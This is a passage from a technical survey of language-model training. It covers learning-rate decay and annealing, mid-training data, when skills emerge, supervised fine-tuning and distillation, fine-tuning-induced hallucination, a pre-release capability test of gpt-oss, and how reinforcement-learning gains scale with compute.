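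Wen and colleagues also tested the valley picture on real training runs. They took two checkpoints from the constant phase and measured the loss along the straight line between their parameters. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, the loss fell steadily from the earlier one to the later one. In a toy model that predicts each token from only the one before, the constant phase taught mainly the nearly certain continuations, while the decay phase improved predictions where several continuations were plausible. Wen and colleagues suggest that facts are mostly nearly certain continuations. If that carries over to large models, the constant phase teaches most of the knowledge and the decay phase improves the model's estimates where the text is uncertain. But their language models had only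 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and real loss landscapes have far more dimensions than the valley picture.

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints can also remove the bouncing. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constant learning rate with suitable averaging did better than a cosine schedule. The Olmo team averaged two mid-training runs of the larger Olmo 3, which may have worked partly for this reason. The separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the team's composite of mathematics tests, and the averaged model scored 69.7.

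The model with the lowest loss at the end of pretraining isn't always the best starting point for later training. Microsoft AI lowered its learning rate to a tenth of the peak instead of the more common hundredth, because decaying it less gave better results after RL.

### Better data at the end

Developers often change the training text as they lower the learning rate, so a late jump in scores can come from either change. Mo and colleagues argue that selected data helps at this stage because noisy web text has diminishing returns. tmychow lists annealing, which means training on better data while the learning rate falls, among the techniques that let mid-2024 models match GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size.

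Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an early example of both the gains and their limits. Meta annealed pretrained models on the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and tested them on other problems from the same benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta concluded that the larger model could already reason well enough without practice on such problems.

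*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. Meta annealed the large model over only its last 40 million tokens, or two and a half batches of 16 million, while the learning rate fell from an already tiny 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. The model's parameters could hardly change in that time, so it would have learnt little from any data. Both explanations fit the result, and telling them apart would require a longer anneal of the large model.

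Ettinger and colleagues tested several later open models, including Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project, before and after the late stages of training. In the table, the share of tokens counts parallel runs separately, and the mathematics and code scores combine several tests.

| Model | Late stages' share of tokens | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
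| Olmo 2 7B | 3.6% | 12.7 → 41.7 | 7.1 → 10.4 | 59.8 → 63.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.7% | 23.5 → 59.8 | 19.8 → 31.9 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Marin 8B | 10% | 11.2 → 40.5 | 8.0 → 20.8 | 58.5 → 67.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 20% | 19.2 → 29.3 | 9.9 → 19.0 | 58.3 → 65.0 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 8.5% | 33.2 → 53.9 | 16.0 → 20.5 | 72.3 → 75.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 3.5% | 48.4 → 69.7 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Marin 32B | 17% | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
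| Apertus 70B | 20% | 34.2 → 40.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 67.3 → 69.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | 18% | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.2 → 75.6 |

Three of the four small models got most of their final mathematics score in the late stages. None of the five larger models did, and in all four families with two sizes, the larger model gained fewer points in mathematics. MMLU scores are evidence against the claim at every size. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the smaller Olmo 3 was already 37 points above chance before mid-training, and it gained fewer than 5 points during it. The late stages also can't make up for size on this exam. Olmo 2 7B scored 63.7 when finished, while Olmo 2 32B scored 72.3 before its mid-training.

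*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports an even weaker effect. Separate participants trained its 72-billion-parameter model together over the internet, first on about 1.09 trillion tokens and then on 14.2 billion more in an annealing phase. During annealing, the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Its scores on six other tests of science questions and common sense changed by at most 0.8 points, and four of the six fell.

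The Olmo team's shorter trials separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. In one, the team annealed on 5 billion tokens of web text, then repeated the run with synthetic reasoning problems mixed in. The reasoning data raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and a test of writing Python functions from 7.9 to 19.5, while MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7. Both runs decayed the learning rate, so the choice of text accounts for these differences. In a full-length trial of 100 billion tokens, leaving out the reasoning traces and instructions lowered the mathematics composite from 48.7 to 43.1. A late stage improves the skills that its data covers and can weaken others. The long-context extension, the final stage of Olmo 3's base training, lowered the smaller model's mathematics score from 59.8 to 54.4 and the larger model's from 69.7 to 61.4.

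Leaked test questions can also inflate late gains. Ettinger and colleagues found benchmark material, sometimes including whole test sets, in several public datasets used for mid-training. They ran the same 100-billion-token stage with and without the leaked material, and some scores were substantially lower without it. GSM8K scores were higher without it, probably because the leaked copies used a different format from the test. Some of the removed text was also legitimate training material for the same skills, so the drops somewhat overstate the effect of the leak.

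*Closing the Loop* (2026) comes close to stating the final-phase claim for looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. It credits mid-training with "most of the reasoning improvement", and the GSM8K score rose from 35.3 to 83.3. But mid-training took 100 billion tokens after 210 billion of pretraining, so it was about a third of the run. It also used instruction-response pairs and trained only on the responses, much as supervised fine-tuning does. The GSM8K test format changed too, from five worked examples in plain text for the earlier checkpoint to a chat format without examples for the later one. On MMLU, with the same format both times, the gain was about nine points. The result shows how much a small model can gain from practice on school mathematics, but gives little support to a claim about large runs in general.

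The very end of a run may be the wrong place for selected data, even if the data is valuable. The re-evaluation study tests a finished model on each batch of its own training text and plots the loss in training order. The loss is lowest on batches from somewhat before the end, so the model has absorbed those best. The last batches have little effect because the learning rate is nearly zero by then. In continued pretraining of a 3.9-billion-parameter model, the selected data helped most when it came halfway through, whatever the learning rate.

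The data used late in a run doesn't have to be new, either. Microsoft AI took all of its mid-training text from the pretraining corpus and filtered it for quality. It raised the share of science and mathematics from 21% to 35% and kept code at about 55%. This stage used 3.55 trillion tokens, which was nearly 11% of the whole run and more than twice the number used to train Chinchilla.

### Which skills come early and which come late

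One hypothesis is that a model learns many small skills, each fairly suddenly, and that the loss curve looks smooth because it averages over all of them. Researchers can use public checkpoints to check when particular skills appear.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares what several checkpoints of one model detect in text. After 1 to 4 billion tokens of training, the features that matter most respond to parts of words, such as suffixes and irregular plurals. By 286 billion tokens, more of them respond to grammar and meaning, such as names or nouns in technical writing. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo model changed in a similar way, though it kept more of its simple features, such as those for line breaks. Its early features were present after 4 billion tokens, about 0.1% of its training.

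*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned 91 small tasks, recording when each model first passed a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, on each task. The models learned copying first, then simple operations such as capitalizing letters, then changes of word form, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The order was similar across models, even those trained on very different text, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order).

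Many of the tasks combine simpler ones. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", for instance, a model has to form the word "running" and write it in capitals. The combined task came no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, and it came before both in only three. One reason some abilities appear late, then, is that they depend on others. Liu and colleagues could also predict a combined task's progress fairly well from the progress of tasks with similar internal representations in the model.

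The study followed each run only through its first trillion tokens, so all this happened within that span. For the smaller Olmo 3, that is about a sixth of pretraining, so even the "late" skills it had learnt by then came early in its full run. But the tasks were easy enough that a billion-parameter model could eventually learn them, and harder abilities could keep appearing for much longer.

*How2Everything* (2026) tracks one harder skill, writing how-to procedures, through the whole training of two Olmo 2 models. The first eight rows of the table give the share of pretraining steps completed.

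| Point in training | Olmo 2 1B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 8.39 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 8.84 |
| 100% | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 |

The larger model reached two thirds of its final pretraining score in the first fifth of the run, gained little for a long time, and then more than doubled its score in mid-training. This is weaker evidence for the final-phase claim than the scores alone suggest, because the pretraining checkpoints hadn't had a full learning-rate decay or much practice at following instructions. Their low scores partly reflect abilities they couldn't yet show reliably. The smaller model gained 5 points in the same type of mid-training, compared with 12 for the larger one.

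Some skills can still appear late in a run, when the loss is barely falling, because they depend on the loss crossing a threshold. Suppose, in the 70-billion-parameter example, that three skills appear when the loss falls below 2.2, 2.0 and 1.95. By the formula, the model reaches these levels after 3%, 31% and 75% of its tokens. The last two thresholds are only 0.05 apart, but getting from one to the other takes 44% of the run. A skill that needs a loss of 1.93 would never appear in this run, and the developer would have to train longer or use a larger model.

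### What an unfinished run is worth

The value of an unfinished run depends on whether its developer can still lower the learning rate. Wen and colleagues found that a decay lasting about 10% of the run is enough, and that the exact share matters little. If the same 1.4-trillion-token run used a constant learning rate and stopped halfway, it would need another 78 billion tokens of decay, for a total of 778 billion. By the formula, its loss would be 0.029 higher than the full run's, for 56% of the compute. That difference is about two fifths of the full 0.07 gain from ten times the compute. A run that stopped at 80% would need about 124 billion tokens of decay, and its loss would be only about 0.006 higher than the full run's.

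These are losses on general text, and a skill that appears only during the missing part of training would be absent altogether. On the how-to test, the 7-billion-parameter model had reached 85% of its end-of-pretraining score after 80% of pretraining.

On a cosine schedule, a checkpoint's learning rate depends on when the run stops. With Microsoft AI's settings, the rate is still 55% of its peak halfway through pretraining but only 19% at the 80% mark, close to the final 10%. A checkpoint from that late in the run has had most of its decay. Testing one from halfway as it stands would understate its capability, because much of the decay is still to come.

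Finishing the model takes little compute compared with the training before it. The main pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024. Both mid-training runs, with averaging and evaluation, took about a day and a half. Developers already finish partly trained models for other reasons. To compare datasets, for example, Meta took a half-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens.

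The long phase is still necessary. In the valley picture, the decay brings the model down to the river but moves it only a little further along, so the loss it reaches depends on how far it had already travelled. Selected data can itself add skills, as *Closing the Loop* shows with a fairly short run. The best direct test of how much the long phase contributes would be to give the same late stage to checkpoints from 10%, 50% and 100% of a large run. Meta came close to this with its half-trained model, but used it to rank datasets, not checkpoints.

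A developer who finishes a model early can also continue the run later. Earlier studies found that raising the learning rate again after a cosine schedule damages performance, and that repairing the damage takes a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues didn't see this damage when they raised the rate after a short decay from a constant rate. They trained models to 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens in one continuous run, lowering the rate before each target and then raising it again from the finished checkpoint. The models did about as well as separate cosine runs tuned for each length, and better than models whose training resumed from the checkpoint before each decay.

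## What supervised fine-tuning and distillation add

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in making a base model useful to talk to. A small set of examples can change how the model behaves, and a larger set can raise scores on the skills it covers, but fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. Some of its largest gains come from examples written by a stronger model, so they depend on that model already existing.

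### Why a thousand examples can change so much

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so each step makes the example answer slightly more likely. This can have a large effect because a base model gives some probability to many kinds of continuation. After "How long should I boil an egg?" it might write an answer, a joke or more questions about eggs. If *f* stands for the kind of continuation, the probability of a text *y* after a prompt *x* is

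*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*f* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *f*, *x*), summed over all *f*.

Suppose a model writes a helpful answer 5% of the time, and 60% of those answers are correct, so a user gets a correct answer 3% of the time. If fine-tuning makes the model answer helpfully 95% of the time, and 60% of those answers are still correct, the user gets a correct answer 57% of the time, even though fine-tuning has added no knowledge. Every training example, whatever its subject, teaches the model to answer helpfully, so this change takes few examples. But a fact about one town may appear in only one example, and the others don't help teach it.

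### The view that fine-tuning is superficial

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. To test it, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), with no RL. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or selected the rest by hand.

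Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half excellent and failed six. In trials on a smaller model, better and more varied training examples helped, but adding more of the same kind did little.

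Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley reached a similar view in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet the models did no better than their base models on MMLU, on a coding test or on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The fine-tuned models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most fine-tuning did so 81% of the time. Using a larger base model raised the benchmark scores, but adding more imitation data didn't.

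Narrower training worked better. The Berkeley team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and fine-tuned the same bases on those instead. The scores on that test were:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |
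| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

Fine-tuning on the targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning as training a model to extract knowledge it already has. That view fits a gain from so few examples, though the model may also have learned new facts from some of the questions.

The Berkeley results also weaken the evidence from LIMA, because crowd workers preferred confident, well-structured answers even when they were wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) show that preference and accuracy can differ widely. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers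 to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. LIMA is good evidence that models can learn style from few examples, but much weaker evidence about capability.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores rose as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a fitted constant. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by 2^(1/*b*). If *b* were 5, a doubling would raise a score of 40% to about 46%. The law must eventually fail because no score can exceed 100%.

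They also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of 7,500 mathematics problems. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

A defender could reply that the extra examples only made an existing skill more reliable. The original hypothesis can't settle this, because it doesn't define "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that researchers can measure. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, this is

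*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T* when it can use θ.

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program with the model but would need a very long one without it.

On their own, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. Programs this short mostly consist of a prompt with a few examples, compressed using the model's own predictions. The team started from a checkpoint from before mid-training, so this ability didn't depend on the practice data at the end of the run. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that.

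This supports the hypothesis for moderately good scores, but the evidence is weaker at the top of the range. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score any program reached on GSM8K was 58.4% from the base model and 82.8% from the post-trained one. Full post-training may therefore add something that short programs can't get from the base model. However, some of the gain may come from mid-training, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The program lengths are also only upper limits, because shorter programs may exist.

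The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest, because Raghavendra and colleagues count a rise in accuracy as a gain in capability, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues also consider how much information that rise required. In practice, developers use far more than a thousand examples. Interconnects puts the rough industry norm at a million prompts, and says that LIMA's result about style misleads casual readers about performance.

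### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

In classic distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only the text it generates, so much of what people now call distillation is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's text.

That text is especially useful when it includes the reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 tokens to work through. A student trained on the answer alone has to learn to get from the question to the result in one step, which it may be unable to do. Including the reasoning breaks that step into thousands of small predictions, and the student is corrected on each one. In RL, the student would first have to find a correct solution itself.

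The best-known test comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained largely by RL from a 671-billion-parameter base model. The company then fine-tuned six smaller open models, without any RL, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for strong high-school students), a set of MATH problems, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

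| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, distillation beat RL on every test, by nearly 26 points on AIME. Even with a majority vote of 64 answers, the RL model scored only 60.0 on AIME, well below the distilled model's score from single attempts. But the comparison leaves out the cost of building R1. It also doesn't show either method's limit, since a longer RL run might have raised the RL model's scores further, and DeepSeek expects that adding RL to the distilled models would improve them substantially.

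Differences in training data may partly explain why DeepSeek saw these gains when, two years earlier, the Berkeley team found that imitating a stronger model added almost nothing. The Berkeley team's general conversations contained little that would help on its benchmarks, though its targeted data did help. DeepSeek's samples included a lot of step-by-step reasoning, which its tests measure. DeepSeek also used more examples and newer base models, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed.

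It is also unclear how many samples a student needs. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a mathematical study presented at ICML 2026, finds that supervised fine-tuning works best with a small number of carefully chosen, difficult examples, and that too many can weaken useful structure from pretraining. DeepSeek's students did well after training on a very large set, but a smaller one might have been enough.

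A student model's size limits what it can learn. All the students learned from the same samples, but the smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH and only 26% on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four choices scores 25%, it scored 33.8%. The base model also matters. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the Qwen model less than half its size.

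None of the six students matched R1 on any of these tests. Gudibande and colleagues had expected this, describing imitation models as roughly bounded by the model they copy. A company that is behind can use distillation to get much of a leader's ability into a small model cheaply. Fine-tuning looks extremely efficient when only the student's own training is counted, because that leaves out the cost of the teacher's pretraining and RL, which produced the ability.

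The company with the best model has no stronger model to distill from. It can fine-tune on the model's own best attempts, as DeepSeek did at one stage of making R1, but the new information comes from whatever selects those attempts, much as it does in RL. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### New facts and lost skills

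Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it less reliable about facts it does know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports an experiment in which the model already knew the answers to half the training questions. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly, and its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) increased linearly with the number of unknown examples it had learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

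One explanation is that the model learns to guess. If it has no information about where a town is, but training rewards it for naming a country anyway, it may learn to answer confidently with or without the facts. The Berkeley team gave this as a reason not to train a model to imitate one with more knowledge.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points to a different cause, interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had code-like names such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model learned many new facts without this damage. This result favours interference over a habit of guessing as the main cause, because guessing should have done similar harm with both kinds of name.

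Developers can partly remedy this by removing examples that the model doesn't know, or by freezing some of its parameters when the aim is to teach a task and not new facts. The same study also finds that self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to its earlier ones, lets it learn new facts with less damage to old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that mixing old material into the new training data helps only partly. In its experiments on facts about individuals, performance on facts from pretraining dropped quickly, while new facts took many steps to learn. *Stick to What You Know* describes an approach in which researchers add the facts by continued pretraining before fine-tuning.

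Raghavendra and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 100 news events from after its training data ended. They report that a model already fine-tuned on multistep questions learned and used new facts better than the base model did. So fine-tuning can add knowledge, but it is slower and riskier than learning the same facts in pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken skills a model already has. In the Berkeley experiment, training on general conversations cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions from 17 to 10. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with RL at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved earlier abilities much better. How far the model had moved from its base on the new task predicted how much it lost. The paper measured this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that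 two models give to the same answers and is zero when those probabilities are identical.

For example, suppose a base model uses one correct method 30% of the time and another correct method 0.1% of the time. Training it to use only the first gives a KL divergence from the base of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Training it to use only the second gives ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, so it will find the common method 300 times as often and will usually settle on that. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to copy whichever method the examples use. Answers from a different model may well use methods that are rare for the student, so distillation could risk more forgetting than training on the student's own answers.

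### A test of how far post-training can go

Developers who release a model's parameters can't control what others do with it, so they have reason to ask how much capability further training could add. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of this on gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained one private version to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry, and another in cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a large computing budget. The company concluded that neither version reached High, the capability threshold in its framework for severe risks.

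This was mostly RL, not supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, and some of the data came from human experts, so the result is evidence about post-training as a whole. A strong team tried to push one existing model past a fixed level and failed, as one would expect if the model's earlier training limits what post-training can reach.

The evidence for a ceiling is still limited. A threshold shows whether a model passed a certain level, not how much it improved, and OpenAI says the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds because better tools or prompting could raise them. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, so the model had less knowledge in that area for further training to draw out than its size would suggest. Outside experts who reviewed the method made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI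 acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. The test covers one model and mid-2025 methods, so a stronger base model might well cross the same threshold with the same training.

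## How gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b measured how the model performed after one round of RL, but not how much more it would have improved with ten times the compute. Since 2025, researchers have published curves showing how scores change as RL compute grows. In most of them, the score rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Some runs level off well short of a perfect score, and the level they reach depends on the training method, the model and the length of its answers.

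### One training step

The best-documented large example is R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek trained it by RL from R1's base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step, or 512 in all, and a response could run to 32,768 tokens. A program gave each response a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, with a further reward for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format.

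DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. It gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so the update reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

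To keep the model from changing too fast, the algorithm limits how much one batch of answers can change a token's probability, and a small penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself. The limit matters because DeepSeek generated answers for 16 steps at a time, so by the last step the model had changed since it generated them.

### Why each attempt teaches so little

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. It carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is *p*, the average information is

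−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0.08 bits when *p* is 1% and 0.01 bits when *p* is 0.1%.

The score also doesn't show which of the thousands of tokens made the answer right or wrong. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct answer also reinforces any pointless detour in it. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

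If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every score equals the group average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Groups of 16 that contain both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
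| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

In RL, a model therefore learns mainly from problems that it sometimes solves. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, more than 98% of the groups used on that problem are wasted. As the model improves, it stops learning from the easiest problems, and the developer needs harder ones.

### R1-Zero's progress

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. On MATH problems, accuracy at the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over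 the run.

Accuracy on AIME and average answer length both rose sharply at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Some of the total gain therefore depends on using more inference compute on each question, and the AIME curve can't show how much the model would have improved with answers of a fixed length.

DeepSeek's whole reinforcement learning (RL) run took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which the company prices at $202,000. That was 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also notes that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. A company planning such an increase would want to know beforehand how much its model will improve.

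### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a way to make such forecasts. Most of their runs used one model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, then trained it by RL on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they had it attempt 1,000 other problems from the same collection, 16 times each. They found that the average score *R* followed an S-shaped curve in the compute *C*:

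*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score. *A* is the performance ceiling, which the score approaches but does not pass however much compute the developer adds. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Late in a run, doubling the compute roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling if *B* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *B* is 2.

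As an example, take a method with *R*₀ = 0.2, *A* = 0.6, *B* = 1 and *C*mid = 1. At 4 units of compute the score is 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 1/4) = 0.52. The table compares this method with a slower one that has a higher ceiling:

| Compute | *A* = 0.6, *C*mid = 1 | *A* = 0.7, *C*mid = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

For the faster method, increasing from 1 to 10 units adds 0.16, but increasing from 10 to 100 adds only 0.03. A developer who compared the two methods at 4 units would choose the wrong one for a large run. Khatri and colleagues found such cases, where a method that led in short runs fell behind in longer ones.

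### What moves the ceiling

The Meta team started from a common recipe and tried changes to it in short runs. The change with the largest effect was doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, which small rounding errors can distort.

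The choice of loss function also affected the ceiling. The widely used DAPO loss drops a token from the update if its probability has already changed too much. The team instead adopted CISPO, which limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update, and reached a clearly higher score. The ceiling also rose when the team left out groups whose answers all had the same score, and when it stopped reusing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

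Other choices, such as how the loss is averaged, how advantages are scaled and how long answers are penalized, mainly changed how fast the score approached the ceiling. Letting the processors that generate answers run continuously, without waiting for each update, made training much more efficient but changed the ceiling only slightly. The efficiency came from cutting idle time, which was the main waste in Olmo 3's RL stage.

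The team combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, every version's estimated ceiling was within about 0.02 of the same value, roughly how much the estimate varied between identical runs. Going back to the DAPO loss, for example, lowered the exponent *B* from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed *A*. The large effects in the first round therefore arose partly because one good choice made up for the lack of another. A low ceiling can come from a fault in the training system, so it is weak evidence about the model's potential until the developer has removed such faults.

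Changes in scale still raised the ceiling of the full recipe. The fitted values, with *C*mid in GPU-hours, were:

| Run | *C*mid | *B* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
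| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 0.035, but with either change, training took more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway point. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

### How far the forecasts hold

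Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first part of a run and then letting the run continue. They used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict scores at 16,000, and for Scout they used the first 16,000 to predict scores at 45,000. In their largest run, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict scores at 100,000. Each time, the later scores were close to the predictions.

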